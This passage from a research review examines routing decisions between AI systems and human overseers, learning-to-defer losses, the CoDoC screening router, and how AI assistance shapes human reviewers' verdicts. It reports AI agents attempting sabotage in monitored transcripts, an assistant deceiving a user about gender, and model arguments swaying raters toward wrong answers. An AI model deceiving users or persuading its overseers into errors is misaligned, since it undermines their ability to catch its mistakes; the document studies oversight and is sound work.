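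The results look somewhat better when compared with using the AI everywhere. Across all 3,163 test items, the best rules that used unassisted people gained 0.9 points over either model alone. With Sonnet, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.0%, and the ceiling was 79.1%.

People could have corrected Gemini on 418 of the test items. A routing rule that chose the party whose answers agreed with each other more made 86 of those corrections. It must also have replaced nearly 60 right answers with wrong ones, since the net gain was only about 28 right answers. A rule that used a fitted cut-off on Gemini's confidence sent people only 54 items and made 15 corrections. A third rule, which predicted each party's chance of being right from both confidence scores, chose Gemini every time and so made no corrections.

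Comparing the two parties' confidence also requires people to judge every item first. At three judgements per item, the 28 extra right answers took nearly 9,500 judgements, or more than 300 each. A cut-off on the AI's confidence alone needs far fewer. With Sonnet, it sent people roughly 300 items and gained about 22 right answers, or about 40 judgements for each, although the statistical interval for that gain included zero. In the fact-checking study, each extra right answer took about 50 judgements. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would choose the comparison rule, but even a small charge for each review would make the cut-off the better choice.

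#### Uncertain for the AI, but not easier for people

An AI's uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate that people would do better. Shi and colleagues looked at items where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. On CulturalBench, which asks whether each of several statements about a culture is true, people alone were right on 33 of these items and Sonnet alone on 17. On a set of reasoning puzzles, people alone were right on 11 and Sonnet alone on 17. A single cut-off across both datasets would send people some answers they are likely to correct and others they are likely to make worse.

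#### Confidently wrong

A router that measures the AI's confidence by agreement among its answers can't detect when the AI gives the same wrong answer every time, so it won't hand those cases to people. On tasks that a household robot should have refused, Sonnet's five answers were unanimous and wrong on 39 items that the human committee got right. The committee could at best match that agreement, and ties went to the AI. Gemini was unanimously wrong on 18 such items.

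The researchers also had another language model read each question and choose who should answer it. Its instructions described kinds of question on which people had done better in the study by Xu and colleagues, such as spotting emotional manipulation. This method was on average about one point less accurate than using the AI alone. Both this method and the agreement-based rule missed about 59% of the available human corrections on the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, compared with 3% or 4% on the other five. An overseer probably cares more about errors on those three datasets than on most of the others.

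Among tasks with explicit instructions, almost all of these missed corrections were on unsafe tasks. People correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. If carrying out an unsafe task is much worse than refusing a safe one, human verdicts are more valuable here than their effect on accuracy suggests.

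#### A pattern the confidence score missed

A CulturalBench question can have more than one true statement, but 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have only one. When Sonnet marked several statements as true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, and the reverse happened on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, it was right and people wrong on 133 questions, and the reverse happened on 20. Giving people every question on which Sonnet marked several statements as true would have gained 73 right answers, or about six percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for the best confidence-based rule.

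The researchers found this pattern by looking at the answers afterwards, so the gain would need checking on new questions. The gain may not require people, since telling Sonnet that usually only one statement is true might correct many of the same errors. Before assigning people to a group of cases, an organisation should check whether it can fix the AI's errors on them directly.

### Which signals separate right answers from wrong ones

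The studies tried four main ways of estimating whether an AI's answer is right:

- **Stated confidence** is the probability that the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- **Self-consistency** is the share of its repeated answers that agree, as in the fact-checking study.
- **A probe** is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right.
- **A trained estimator** is a version of the model with a small set of added weights, which learn from past answers to predict whether a new one is right.

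Stated confidence and self-consistency need only the model's outputs. Probes and trained estimators of this kind need access to the model's internals, which developers of most leading models don't give customers. Shi and colleagues therefore tested the probes and estimators on Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

They compared a trained estimator with self-consistency on items from the study by Xu and colleagues. The table gives AUROC calculated within each dataset, then averaged over datasets. The knowledge column covers story comprehension and graduate-level science, and the deception column covers two sets of transcripts. The last column adds a set of reasoning puzzles.

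| Signal | Knowledge | Deception | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-consistency over five answers | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Trained estimator | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Trained estimator without the model's reasoning | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Estimate from whether four other answers were right | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The last row is a benchmark that no one could use in practice, because it requires the right answers. It shows that Qwen tends to get the same items right or wrong each time, and that the usable signals miss much of this regularity. Overall, the difference between the trained estimator and self-consistency could be due to chance, but on deception the estimator was clearly better. In one of the two sets of transcripts, Qwen gave five identical answers on 62% of items, so self-consistency could not rank those items. The estimator also takes less compute, because it needs one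 answer instead of five.

The published comparison of probes uses calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better on both. Before rescaling, the better of two probes had a calibration error of 12.5 points, compared with 13.0 for self-consistency and 22.1 for stated confidence. After rescaling, stated confidence had the lowest error of the three, at 2.0 points, and the Brier scores of all the signals were between 0.184 and 0.198. Since rescaling had removed most of the miscalibration, such similar scores mean the signals probably differed little in discrimination too.

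A better signal didn't produce a dependable router either. On the robot tasks, routing with the trained estimator led to 59 of the 63 possible human corrections of Qwen's errors on unsafe instructions. A variant that samples many slightly different versions of the added weights and averages their predictions led to only 30. But the router with the trained estimator sent 96% of that dataset's questions to people. It had mostly learned that people were better at the task overall, which a manager could have seen by comparing the averages for people and Qwen. Across datasets, no method consistently did better than always relying on the stronger party.

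All these signals predict whether the AI is right, but the deferral rule also depends on whether the human would be right. Shi and colleagues trained one estimator to predict whether the human would be right. Its AUROC was 0.61 overall and 0.52 on the knowledge tasks, hardly better than chance. Agreement among people was also a weak predictor of whether the committee was right, with an AUROC of 0.64.

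#### Why rescaling doesn't help

Rescaling largely preserves the order of the scores, so it barely changes AUROC. Xu and colleagues found an extreme example on 306 deception items, where rescaling the agreement among GPT-5-mini's answers cut its average calibration error from 25.5 points to 5.2 but left its AUROC at 0.514. The scores contained almost no information, so the rescaled values could do little more than reflect the AI's average accuracy on these items, about 77%. All 39 raw and rescaled signals they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5 on deception, while the best of them reached about 0.8 on a set of 191 items from all eight datasets.

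Rescaling can still help a router that compares the AI's confidence with a person's, because it puts both on the same scale and may change which is higher. But the rescaled scores may be less well calibrated than they appear. After Shi and colleagues rescaled the scores on all their tasks together, the calibration error was between 4 and 9 points for the pooled tasks, but between 14 and 18 within individual datasets. The pooled error was smaller because overconfidence on one task cancelled out underconfidence on another. A service that handles only one kind of task would face the larger error.

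### When deferring by confidence works

In the fact-checking study, the AI's confidence did identify sentences on which people were better. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, its accuracy was 27 points below its overall average, while the human majority's was only 9 points below. As a result, people were eleven points more accurate than the AI on these sentences, although the AI was seven points more accurate overall. Jain and colleagues attribute their success to the AI's larger drop in accuracy and to a fairly well-calibrated confidence score. Fact-checking was also a single task, so one cut-off didn't have to suit several kinds of question.

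The contrast with the later studies is smaller than their conclusions suggest. Routing beat the AI alone by 1.6 points in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, and by 0.9 points with unassisted people in the study by Shi and colleagues. The later researchers also fitted their cut-offs on separate items, while Jain and colleagues did not. Still, a range of cut-offs below 0.74 beat the AI alone in the fact-checking study, so its result doesn't depend on a single lucky cut-off.

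*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested more directly whether better discrimination leads to larger gains. Nine small models chose what to do next in the video game Doom, and a larger model that reasons before answering took over the 30% of decisions each was least confident about. A choice counted as right if it matched the one given by a set of fixed rules. Small models with a higher AUROC tended to gain more compared with handing over a random 30%. The rank correlation was 0.87 over 18 results, though these came from nine models, each tested with the options in two orders.

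One small model was right 56% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.89. Deferring raised its accuracy to 75%, 15 points higher than random deferral did. Another model was right 60% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.61 and gained nothing over random deferral. Someone choosing between them by accuracy alone would have picked the second model, which was the worse choice for such a system.

The first model's high AUROC came almost entirely from differences in its confidence between kinds of situation. Its confidence was high in fights, where it was usually right, and low about when to leave, where it was always wrong. Within a given kind of situation, its AUROC was 0.52. Deferral was still useful because the model's accuracy differed so much between kinds of situation. Confidence scores like these would not help a service whose cases are all of one kind.

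Bailo's small models mostly deferred to a more accurate one, which is the opposite of a strong AI deferring to people. In a further test closer to that situation, a model trained for the game, which was right 86% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.86, deferred to the larger model, which was right 69% of the time. Using confidence to choose which cases to hand over still worked better than choosing at random, but handing over 30% of cases lowered accuracy to 84%, and no amount of deferral raised it above 86%.

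*The Confidence Gate Theorem* describes a check that an organisation can run on past records before it relies on a confidence cut-off. Raising the cut-off never lowers the accuracy of the answers the AI keeps if, and only if, no band of confidence scores has a higher average accuracy than all the scores above it. If people handle the cases below the cut-off, the organisation should run a similar check on how much more accurate they are than the AI. A single cut-off makes sense if people are more accurate than the AI when its confidence is low and become less accurate than it as its confidence rises. If people are less accurate at every confidence level, as they appear to have been in the study by Xu and colleagues, no cut-off on the AI's confidence will help.

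### How far the measurements can be trusted

The people in all three studies were crowd workers. Experts might correct many more of the AI's errors on graduate-level science, where the crowd majority was right on 44% of test items and the AI on 68%. The results also depend on how many people judge each case. On CulturalBench, individuals were right 60% of the time and committees of three 71%. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues at one point had more than twice as many ratings per question from unassisted people as from assisted ones, which made the unassisted people look better until the researchers corrected the imbalance. An organisation should measure how often people can correct the AI with the same number of reviewers per case that it plans to use.

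Some raters may also have used AI. Xu and colleagues allowed it, and Shi and colleagues don't know what outside help people used for most of their datasets. If raters consulted a chatbot, their errors would probably resemble the AI's more closely, and the measured opportunity to correct the AI would be smaller than for people working alone.

The choice of tasks works in the opposite direction. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a model's accuracy was below 70% in a preliminary test, because higher accuracy would leave little to gain, and they rejected several where it was above 95%. The opportunity cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so an organisation whose AI is right 98% of the time on its ordinary work has an opportunity of at most 2%, whatever these studies found on harder items.

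Reference answers are another source of error, because people wrote or checked many of them. In the fact-checking study, they came from higher-quality human raters than the crowd. If those raters made some of the same mistakes as the crowd, the study would overstate how often people were right. For one set of deception transcripts, used in both later studies, the label seems to record whether the AI agent's sabotage succeeded, so a judge who correctly noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-5-mini seemed to be confidently wrong so often on those transcripts, and why its confidence there seemed unrelated to whether it was right.

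Errors in the reference answers matter more as the AI improves. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong label makes a case where only the AI was right look like one where only the human was. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time and the human 82%, with only the human right in 1% of cases (the true opportunity) and only the AI right in 17% (the risk). If a random 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured opportunity is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 17%, or about 1.8%. Nearly half of the cases where only the human seems right would then be labelling errors. The organisation should have someone more reliable than either party recheck those cases before it builds a router to send similar ones to people.

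## Training a deferral rule on the records of both parties

Building a router requires joint records, which are cases for which the organisation has the AI's answer, a human's verdict and the right answer. These records are expensive to collect. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that an organisation can't safely do without them by relying only on how reliable each party is at each level of confidence, for example by following whichever party is more confident.

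### Why separate track records are not enough

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which each party states a calibrated probability of yes, and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into an answer. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, whatever the cases are like, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. This requirement is weak, but they prove that a reliable rule must in effect always follow the same party. It may depart from that party only when another states a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident party are therefore not reliable rules.

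Here is an invented example with 20 cases.

| Cases | Right answer | Human's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Human | AI | More confident party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No | 33% | 78% | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 7 | Yes | 100% | 78% | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | No | 78% | 33% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | Right | Wrong | Right |
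| 7 | Yes | 78% | 100% | Right | Right | Right |
| Total right | | | | 17 | 17 | 16 |

Both parties are calibrated. The human gives a 33% chance of yes on three cases, one of which is a yes, and a 78% chance on nine cases, seven of which are. The same is true of the AI. But following the more confident party gives 16 right answers, one fewer than either party gets alone.

The rule of following the more confident party fails when one party says 33% and the other says 78%. A party that says 33% is 67% confident that the answer is no, so the rule follows the other one. The 78% figure is accurate across all nine cases where a party gives it, but both errors occur when the other party says 33%. Joint records would show that the answer is no every time this combination comes up, and a rule fitted to them would get all 20 cases right. Without joint records, the organisation could still get 18 right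 by following the human except when the AI is certain.

The proof uses the same construction for any rule. If a rule doesn't always follow a given party, it gives the opposite answer to that party's at some combination of the parties' probabilities. One can invent a type of case that produces this combination and that the rule gets wrong. For each party, one then adds a second type of case that the party can't tell apart from the first, in proportions that keep the party calibrated. Each party recognises all other cases with certainty. Every party then does at least as well as the rule, and the party it contradicted does better. Repeating this for each party and pooling the cases produces a set on which the rule does worse than every party.

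The theorem doesn't establish how often such cases arise in practice, and it covers only yes-or-no questions scored as right or wrong. According to Peng and colleagues, combining judgements does work when the parties' predictions are independent or when someone has learned how the parties behave jointly. Errors overlapped a good deal in the studies of people and language models described earlier, so independence isn't a safe assumption.

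Given the exception for certainty, a strong AI could make the decisions while a person overrules only obvious mistakes. But 95% confidence isn't enough for the guarantee, and people who say they are certain are sometimes wrong, so an organisation would still have to check these overrulings against the right answers.

### Adding "defer" to the possible answers

Given joint records, the natural aim is to minimise the system loss, which counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the human's errors on the rest. A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, each meant to reduce the loss a little. But a small change usually leaves every decision, and hence the error count, the same. The count therefore gives almost no information about which changes would help, so training needs a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

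Mozannar and Sontag built one by treating "defer" as an extra answer. For a yes-or-no question, the network divides 100% of probability among yes, no and defer, and the system takes the option with the highest share. The loss on each training case is:

- If the human was right: −log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of defer)
- If the human was wrong: −log(probability of the right answer)

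The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier, which rewards the network for putting probability on the right answer. The second term rewards it for putting probability on deferring, but only in cases the human got right. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so putting more on deferring leaves less for the right answer.

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the system loss. For each kind of case, this one is minimised when each answer gets its true probability divided by 1 + h and "defer" gets h divided by 1 + h, where h is the probability that the human is right. Dividing by the same number doesn't change which option ranks highest, so the system defers when the human is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer.

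In the hard group of the earlier three-group example, the AI was right 60% of the time and the human 75%. The network should therefore put 34% on the AI's preferred answer, 23% on the other answer and 43% on "defer", so it defers. In the easy group, where the figures were 97% and 90%, it should put 51% on the AI's answer and 47% on "defer", so it answers. This version doesn't penalize asking the human, but Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general one that can.

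Because the network learns to answer and to defer at the same time, it can specialise in cases where the human is weak. Raghu and colleagues instead trained the AI alone and then predicted each party's errors separately. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two methods on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated human who recognised five kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training 62.3%. They attribute the difference partly to joint training needing only one network instead of two when data are limited.

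### What later work repaired

The consistency guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Later researchers found several problems that arise when these conditions don't hold.

The 2020 loss can give impossible estimates of the human's accuracy, h. The share given to "defer" should be h divided by 1 + h, which reaches its maximum of 50% when the human is always right, but nothing in the network enforces this limit. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, repeated the photograph experiment with a different simulated human and found that the implied human accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of test images. Such a system may still defer in the right places, but an organisation can't use its estimates to decide whether a review is worth its cost.

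They use a separate yes-or-no output for each possible answer and another for whether the human is right, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. The calibration error for the human's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the older loss with its estimates capped at 100%. They warn that this design might do worse when data are scarce or some classes are much rarer than others.

Consistency also guarantees little when the model is simple, as it often must be when there are few joint records. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed cases that a linear classifier and a linear router could together decide without error. All the earlier methods they tested failed to find a good pair. They also proved that, if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair that does appreciably better than a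 coin flip, even when a perfect pair exists.

The 2020 loss penalises the network for giving the right answer a low probability, even when it correctly defers. Suppose the human is right and the network puts 99% on "defer" and 1% on the right answer. The system will make no mistake, but the loss is 4.6, while an even split between the two would give 1.4, the lowest value possible. Mozannar and colleagues instead add the two probabilities before taking the logarithm, so that the loss is zero in both cases. The network then doesn't have to learn to answer cases that the human handles well. On invented data where the best possible error rate was about 7.5%, training on 1,000 cases with the new loss gave 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method. An exact but slow search gave 11.2%. On realistic datasets, the new loss was only about as good as the best earlier method for each.

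Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is and described a family of losses with both properties.

#### Several experts

A deferral rule can cover several reviewers by including one "defer" option for each. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that simply extending the 2020 loss in this way weights each training case by 1 plus the number of reviewers who got it right. A case that five reviewers got right therefore counts six times as much as one that they all got wrong. Training then concentrates on cases that most people find easy, which are probably not the ones where a strong AI needs correcting.

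A fix by Liu and colleagues rewards only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right. Montreuil and colleagues show that this lowers the scores of the others who were right, so a specialist in something rare may never get any cases. They recommend one output for the answers and an independent one for each expert. On pictures of clothing, this design did better than the extended 2020 loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

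Loss functions that give similar accuracy can require very different amounts of human work. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) compared their own loss for several experts with two earlier ones on photographs of house numbers, using simulated experts. Accuracy was between 95.8% and 96.1% for all three, but the model classified 79% and 65% of the images itself with the earlier losses and 27% with theirs. None of the three included a penalty for consulting an expert. An organisation that pays its reviewers should include one in training, or its router may consult them for almost no benefit.

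### Fitting a router to a finished AI

Few organisations can retrain a frontier model, and even a developer might not want to train one jointly with its reviewers. As Mozannar and colleagues point out, a jointly trained AI may do badly on the cases it hands over, which becomes a problem if the reviewers leave or the organisation wants to automate more. The usual choice is therefore two-stage training, which leaves the AI unchanged and trains only the router. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) treats this as the standard form of the problem.

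For one AI and one human, Mao and colleagues give a simple loss for the router. Let d be the router's score for the human minus its score for the AI, so that a positive d means handing the case over. With no charge for asking, the loss on each training case is:

- Only the human right: log(1 + e^−d), which falls as d rises
- Only the AI right: log(1 + e^d), which falls as d falls
- Both wrong: the sum of these, which is lowest at d = 0
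- Both right: zero

A charge of k for asking adds k × log(1 + e^d) to every case, which favours the AI. For a group of similar cases, the best d is then the logarithm of

- AI's error rate ÷ (human's error rate + k).

The router hands the group over when this ratio is above 1, the same condition as in the deferral rule derived earlier. In the three-group example with k = 0.04, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.29, or about 1.4, for the hard cases and 0.15 ÷ 0.16, or about 0.9, for the medium ones. The router therefore hands over only the hard cases.

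Mao and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent and that it finds a perfect router if one exists within the chosen class of models. In their experiments with three simulated experts, a version of it for several experts beat an earlier two-stage loss by less than one point on each of four image datasets. If an organisation's router performs poorly, the main reason is therefore unlikely to be the choice of loss and more likely to be a shortage of useful records.

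### Few records show when to hand over

A router learns where to send cases from examples where exactly one party is right, and it learns when to defer to the human only from those where the human is right. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the human alone was right on 8.9% of items. At that rate, 1,000 cases judged by both parties would include about 89 where only the human was right. In about 279, only the AI would be right, and in the other 632 or so, both would be right or both wrong. If a better AI reduced the human-only share to 1%, the router would have only about ten cases per 1,000 from which to learn when to defer to the human.

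Ten or even 89 examples are not many for learning which cases people should decide. Suppose that in 5% of an organisation's cases, all of one kind, only the human is right 20% of the time and only the AI is right 10% of the time. Letting people decide all of these cases would raise accuracy on them by ten percentage points. But 1,000 records contain only 50 such cases, with about ten human corrections and five AI corrections, and the standard error of the human's lead is 7.6 points. For the lead to be two standard errors above zero, the organisation needs about 116 cases of this kind, or roughly 2,300 doubly judged cases overall. This assumes someone has already thought of the group. A router that searches many possible groups will find some where people seem to do better only by chance.

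One response is to fill in missing human verdicts. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the human would err, then used its predictions as training data for the rest. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, versus 95.1% for a method that compared the two parties' confidence. This works only if human errors are predictable, but Shi and colleagues had little success predicting them on oversight tasks.

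When a new version of the AI arrives, an organisation can also run it on the old cases at little cost and reuse the human verdicts. This works only if people reached those verdicts without seeing the AI's answer and the cases were not in the new model's training data. The new version will correctly answer some cases that previously only the humans got right.

The human records go out of date too. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study became more accurate with practice, so a router fitted to their early verdicts would have underestimated them. Reviewers also leave, and their replacements may be good at different things. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the theory of surrogate losses to rules that keep learning as cases arrive and the experts vary.

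Once a router is in use, the records include human judgments only for the cases it sends to people, so the organisation can't tell whether people have become better than the AI at the rest. To find out, it has to send people some of the cases that the AI would normally decide.

### CoDoC, a router for medical screening

The best-documented application of a separate router is CoDoC, a system from a team mostly at Google. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. They chose two-stage training because regulators and manufacturers often don't allow changes to a diagnostic AI.

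CoDoC needs three pieces of information from each past case: the AI's confidence that the patient is ill, the clinician's opinion and the result of a later test. It uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinician does better at each confidence score, and defers to the clinician in the ranges where the clinician does better. CoDoC smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine where a range begins or ends. Smoothing worked better than searching directly for the best cut-offs when the researchers had fewer than 1,000 cases to fit the rule, but the two methods gave nearly identical results with large datasets.

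The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from British and American women and on chest X-rays from people in Bangladesh who might have tuberculosis. For tuberculosis, they used five commercial AI systems, and the decision was whether to order a laboratory test. The table gives sensitivity, the share of ill people flagged, followed by specificity, the share of healthy people cleared. For the British mammograms, it shows results from the settings meant to raise specificity.

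| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | CoDoC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK mammograms, one reader | 64.9% / 93.9% | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.4% / 96.5% |
| UK mammograms, two readers and arbitration | 64.9% / 93.9% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| Tuberculosis, system 1 | 90.9% / 65.6% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
| Tuberculosis, system 2 | 89.5% / 62.5% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.3% / 64.2% |
| Tuberculosis, system 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
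| Tuberculosis, system 4 | 91.9% / 67.9% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 90.6% / 70.8% |
| Tuberculosis, system 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

In the first row, the AI was slightly better than a single reader on both measures. CoDoC raised specificity by a further 2.6 points with only 0.15 human readings per case, and the half-point loss of sensitivity was within the margin the researchers allowed. In the second row, the AI was weaker than the full British procedure, but CoDoC improved specificity by 0.8 points and cut readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

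The tuberculosis results are more relevant to an AI that outperforms its overseers. Dvijotham and colleagues report that all five systems did better than the radiologists, though the second and third were barely ahead. Deferral raised specificity significantly for the first three, by 1.7 to 5.0 points, but required a human reading for roughly one in every three or four people. Avoiding one unnecessary laboratory test took at least five readings with the third system, which gained the most, and at least fifteen with the second.

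For the two strongest systems, specificity rose but sensitivity fell by a point or more, and the researchers found no overall improvement. They then checked whether a better router could have succeeded. They fitted one with up to ten separate score bands directly to the test cases, and even with this unfair advantage it did hardly any better than the AI alone. An organisation can run the same check on its own records before investing in a router. If a rule that has already seen the answers can't beat the AI, no rule based on the same score will do so on new cases.

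This test rules out only routers that use the AI's confidence and nothing else. CoDoC can learn from few cases because it has a single input. At one new American site, 40 cases were enough for it to outperform both the AI and the clinicians. But it can't distinguish between two patients with the same score, even if a radiologist would do much better on one of them. Among British women over 70, the AI had a much lower specificity than the human reader. CoDoC recovered much of the loss by sending more of these women's mammograms to the reader, even though age wasn't an input, but it still didn't do better than the reader alone. A router that also used the patient's age might have, but it would have needed more records to learn from.

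All of these results come from past cases that the AI and the clinicians had judged independently. Screening programmes are unusually good sources of such records because they keep the radiologists' verdicts and later record who was ill. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a later study from Denmark, used 272,008 consecutive mammograms with the radiologists' original assessments. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines the use of AI in live screening rather than on archived cases.

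Outside medicine, the closest successors are the routers that Shi and colleagues fitted to language models, with the mixed results described earlier.

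## Deciding what the human sees before judging

CoDoC learned from doctors who had judged each scan without seeing the AI's opinion. When a router sends a case to a person, the organisation can also show that person some of the AI's work first. This assistance may improve the person's verdict, or it may only make the verdict more like the AI's, in which case there was little point in asking. The organisation can show people:

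- nothing from the AI
- evidence the AI has found, without its verdict
- several candidate answers, with an argument for each
- subtasks into which the AI has divided the question, some with answers already filled in
- the AI's full answer, with its reasoning and confidence

It also has to decide whether people should commit to a verdict of their own before they see any of this.

The main danger is over-reliance, where people accept wrong answers from the AI that they would have rejected on their own. They can also under-rely on the AI by ignoring it when it is right.

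### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested the widest range of options. They divided their fact-checkers into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure, which their router sent to people.

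Only one form of assistance significantly raised overall accuracy. It showed people the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw the evidence were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy with the evidence was 73.3%. The researchers report 69.3% for people without help, but their separate figures imply about two points less, so the gain was somewhere between four and six points.

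People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding the AI's confidence score didn't solve the problem, even though the score was low for all of these sentences. Showing the two opposing outputs caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right. People may have ignored them, since they contained twice as much text as the next longest form of assistance.

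Showing a person the AI's evidence may be safer than showing them its verdict, because an AI can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A person who sees only the sources has to reach their own conclusion.

The researchers then repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, to get enough ratings for majority verdicts. With these verdicts on the 280 sentences, the combined system was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% with the original unassisted verdicts, a gain of about 38 right answers out of 1,918. But the unassisted verdicts came from an earlier round, when the fact-checkers had less practice, so some of the gain probably came from experience. In a later round, with more practised people, showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with its confidence score lowered accuracy. An organisation with experienced reviewers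 may therefore do best to show them nothing from the AI.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

Xu and colleagues tried two other forms of assistance on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test items, this raised the accuracy of individual answers from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%.

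About two-thirds of this gain came from items the model had got right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those items and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the items the model had got wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, although people did no worse on the model's errors than they had without help. People had mostly adopted correct suggestions that the organisation could have got by using the model's answer directly. Majority verdicts improved less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, and corrected 17 of the model's errors instead of 19.

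The other method divided each item into about nine subtasks. The model answered all of them, and people also answered those on which its confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined the results into a final answer. Majority accuracy fell with subtasks, from 35.2% to 29.5%, according to the paper's detailed results, although its introduction describes both methods as improving human accuracy. The method got none of the 17 deception items right, while people without help got nine and the model alone got 14. The model's subtasks covered the subject matter of the conversations, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI assistant in them was behaving suspiciously. On the other 105 items, the method got 36 right and people without help got 34.

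Shi and colleagues revised both methods to avoid these problems. Their raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. For subtasks, the researchers used Gemini, told it to explain how each subtask related to the overall question, and let raters edit the answers it had filled in.

The table compares committees of three with and without this help. Each method has its own baseline because Sonnet and Gemini made different errors. The figures for items the AI got right, and for the opportunity and ceiling with help, are derived from the published results.

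| | No help, compared with Sonnet | Candidate answers from Sonnet | No help, compared with Gemini | Subtasks from Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Where the AI was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

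Overall accuracy barely changed when committees saw candidate answers, but they corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors than unassisted committees did. Even a perfect router would be more than five points less accurate with these committees than with unassisted people. Subtasks were associated with higher overall accuracy but a similar loss of corrections. On detailed household plans that a robot should have refused, committee accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

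These comparisons don't establish that assistance caused the differences. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. On the household-robot tasks, only 11 people gave all the unassisted ratings. The assistants also worked without web search, while the models in the comparison could search on two of the factual datasets. This may partly explain why accuracy on searchable facts was 26 points lower with candidate answers. Still, over-reliance is a plausible explanation for the general pattern, since Jain and colleagues found it in a more controlled comparison.

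#### How the help misled people

Offering alternatives did little to help people reject a wrong answer. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose a listed candidate picked the right one on a set of deception questions, and 16% on questions about which reply a user had preferred. Xu and colleagues had found that people tended to settle on the first suggestion. But Shi and colleagues randomised the order and hid the model's confidence, so the arguments themselves may have persuaded people to choose the answer Sonnet preferred.

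In one example, an AI assistant answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the deception. Sonnet's preferred answer came with an argument that the second message was truthful. The correct answer came with a much weaker argument, that "one could argue" the assistant had implied a gender. Two of the three assisted raters chose the wrong answer.

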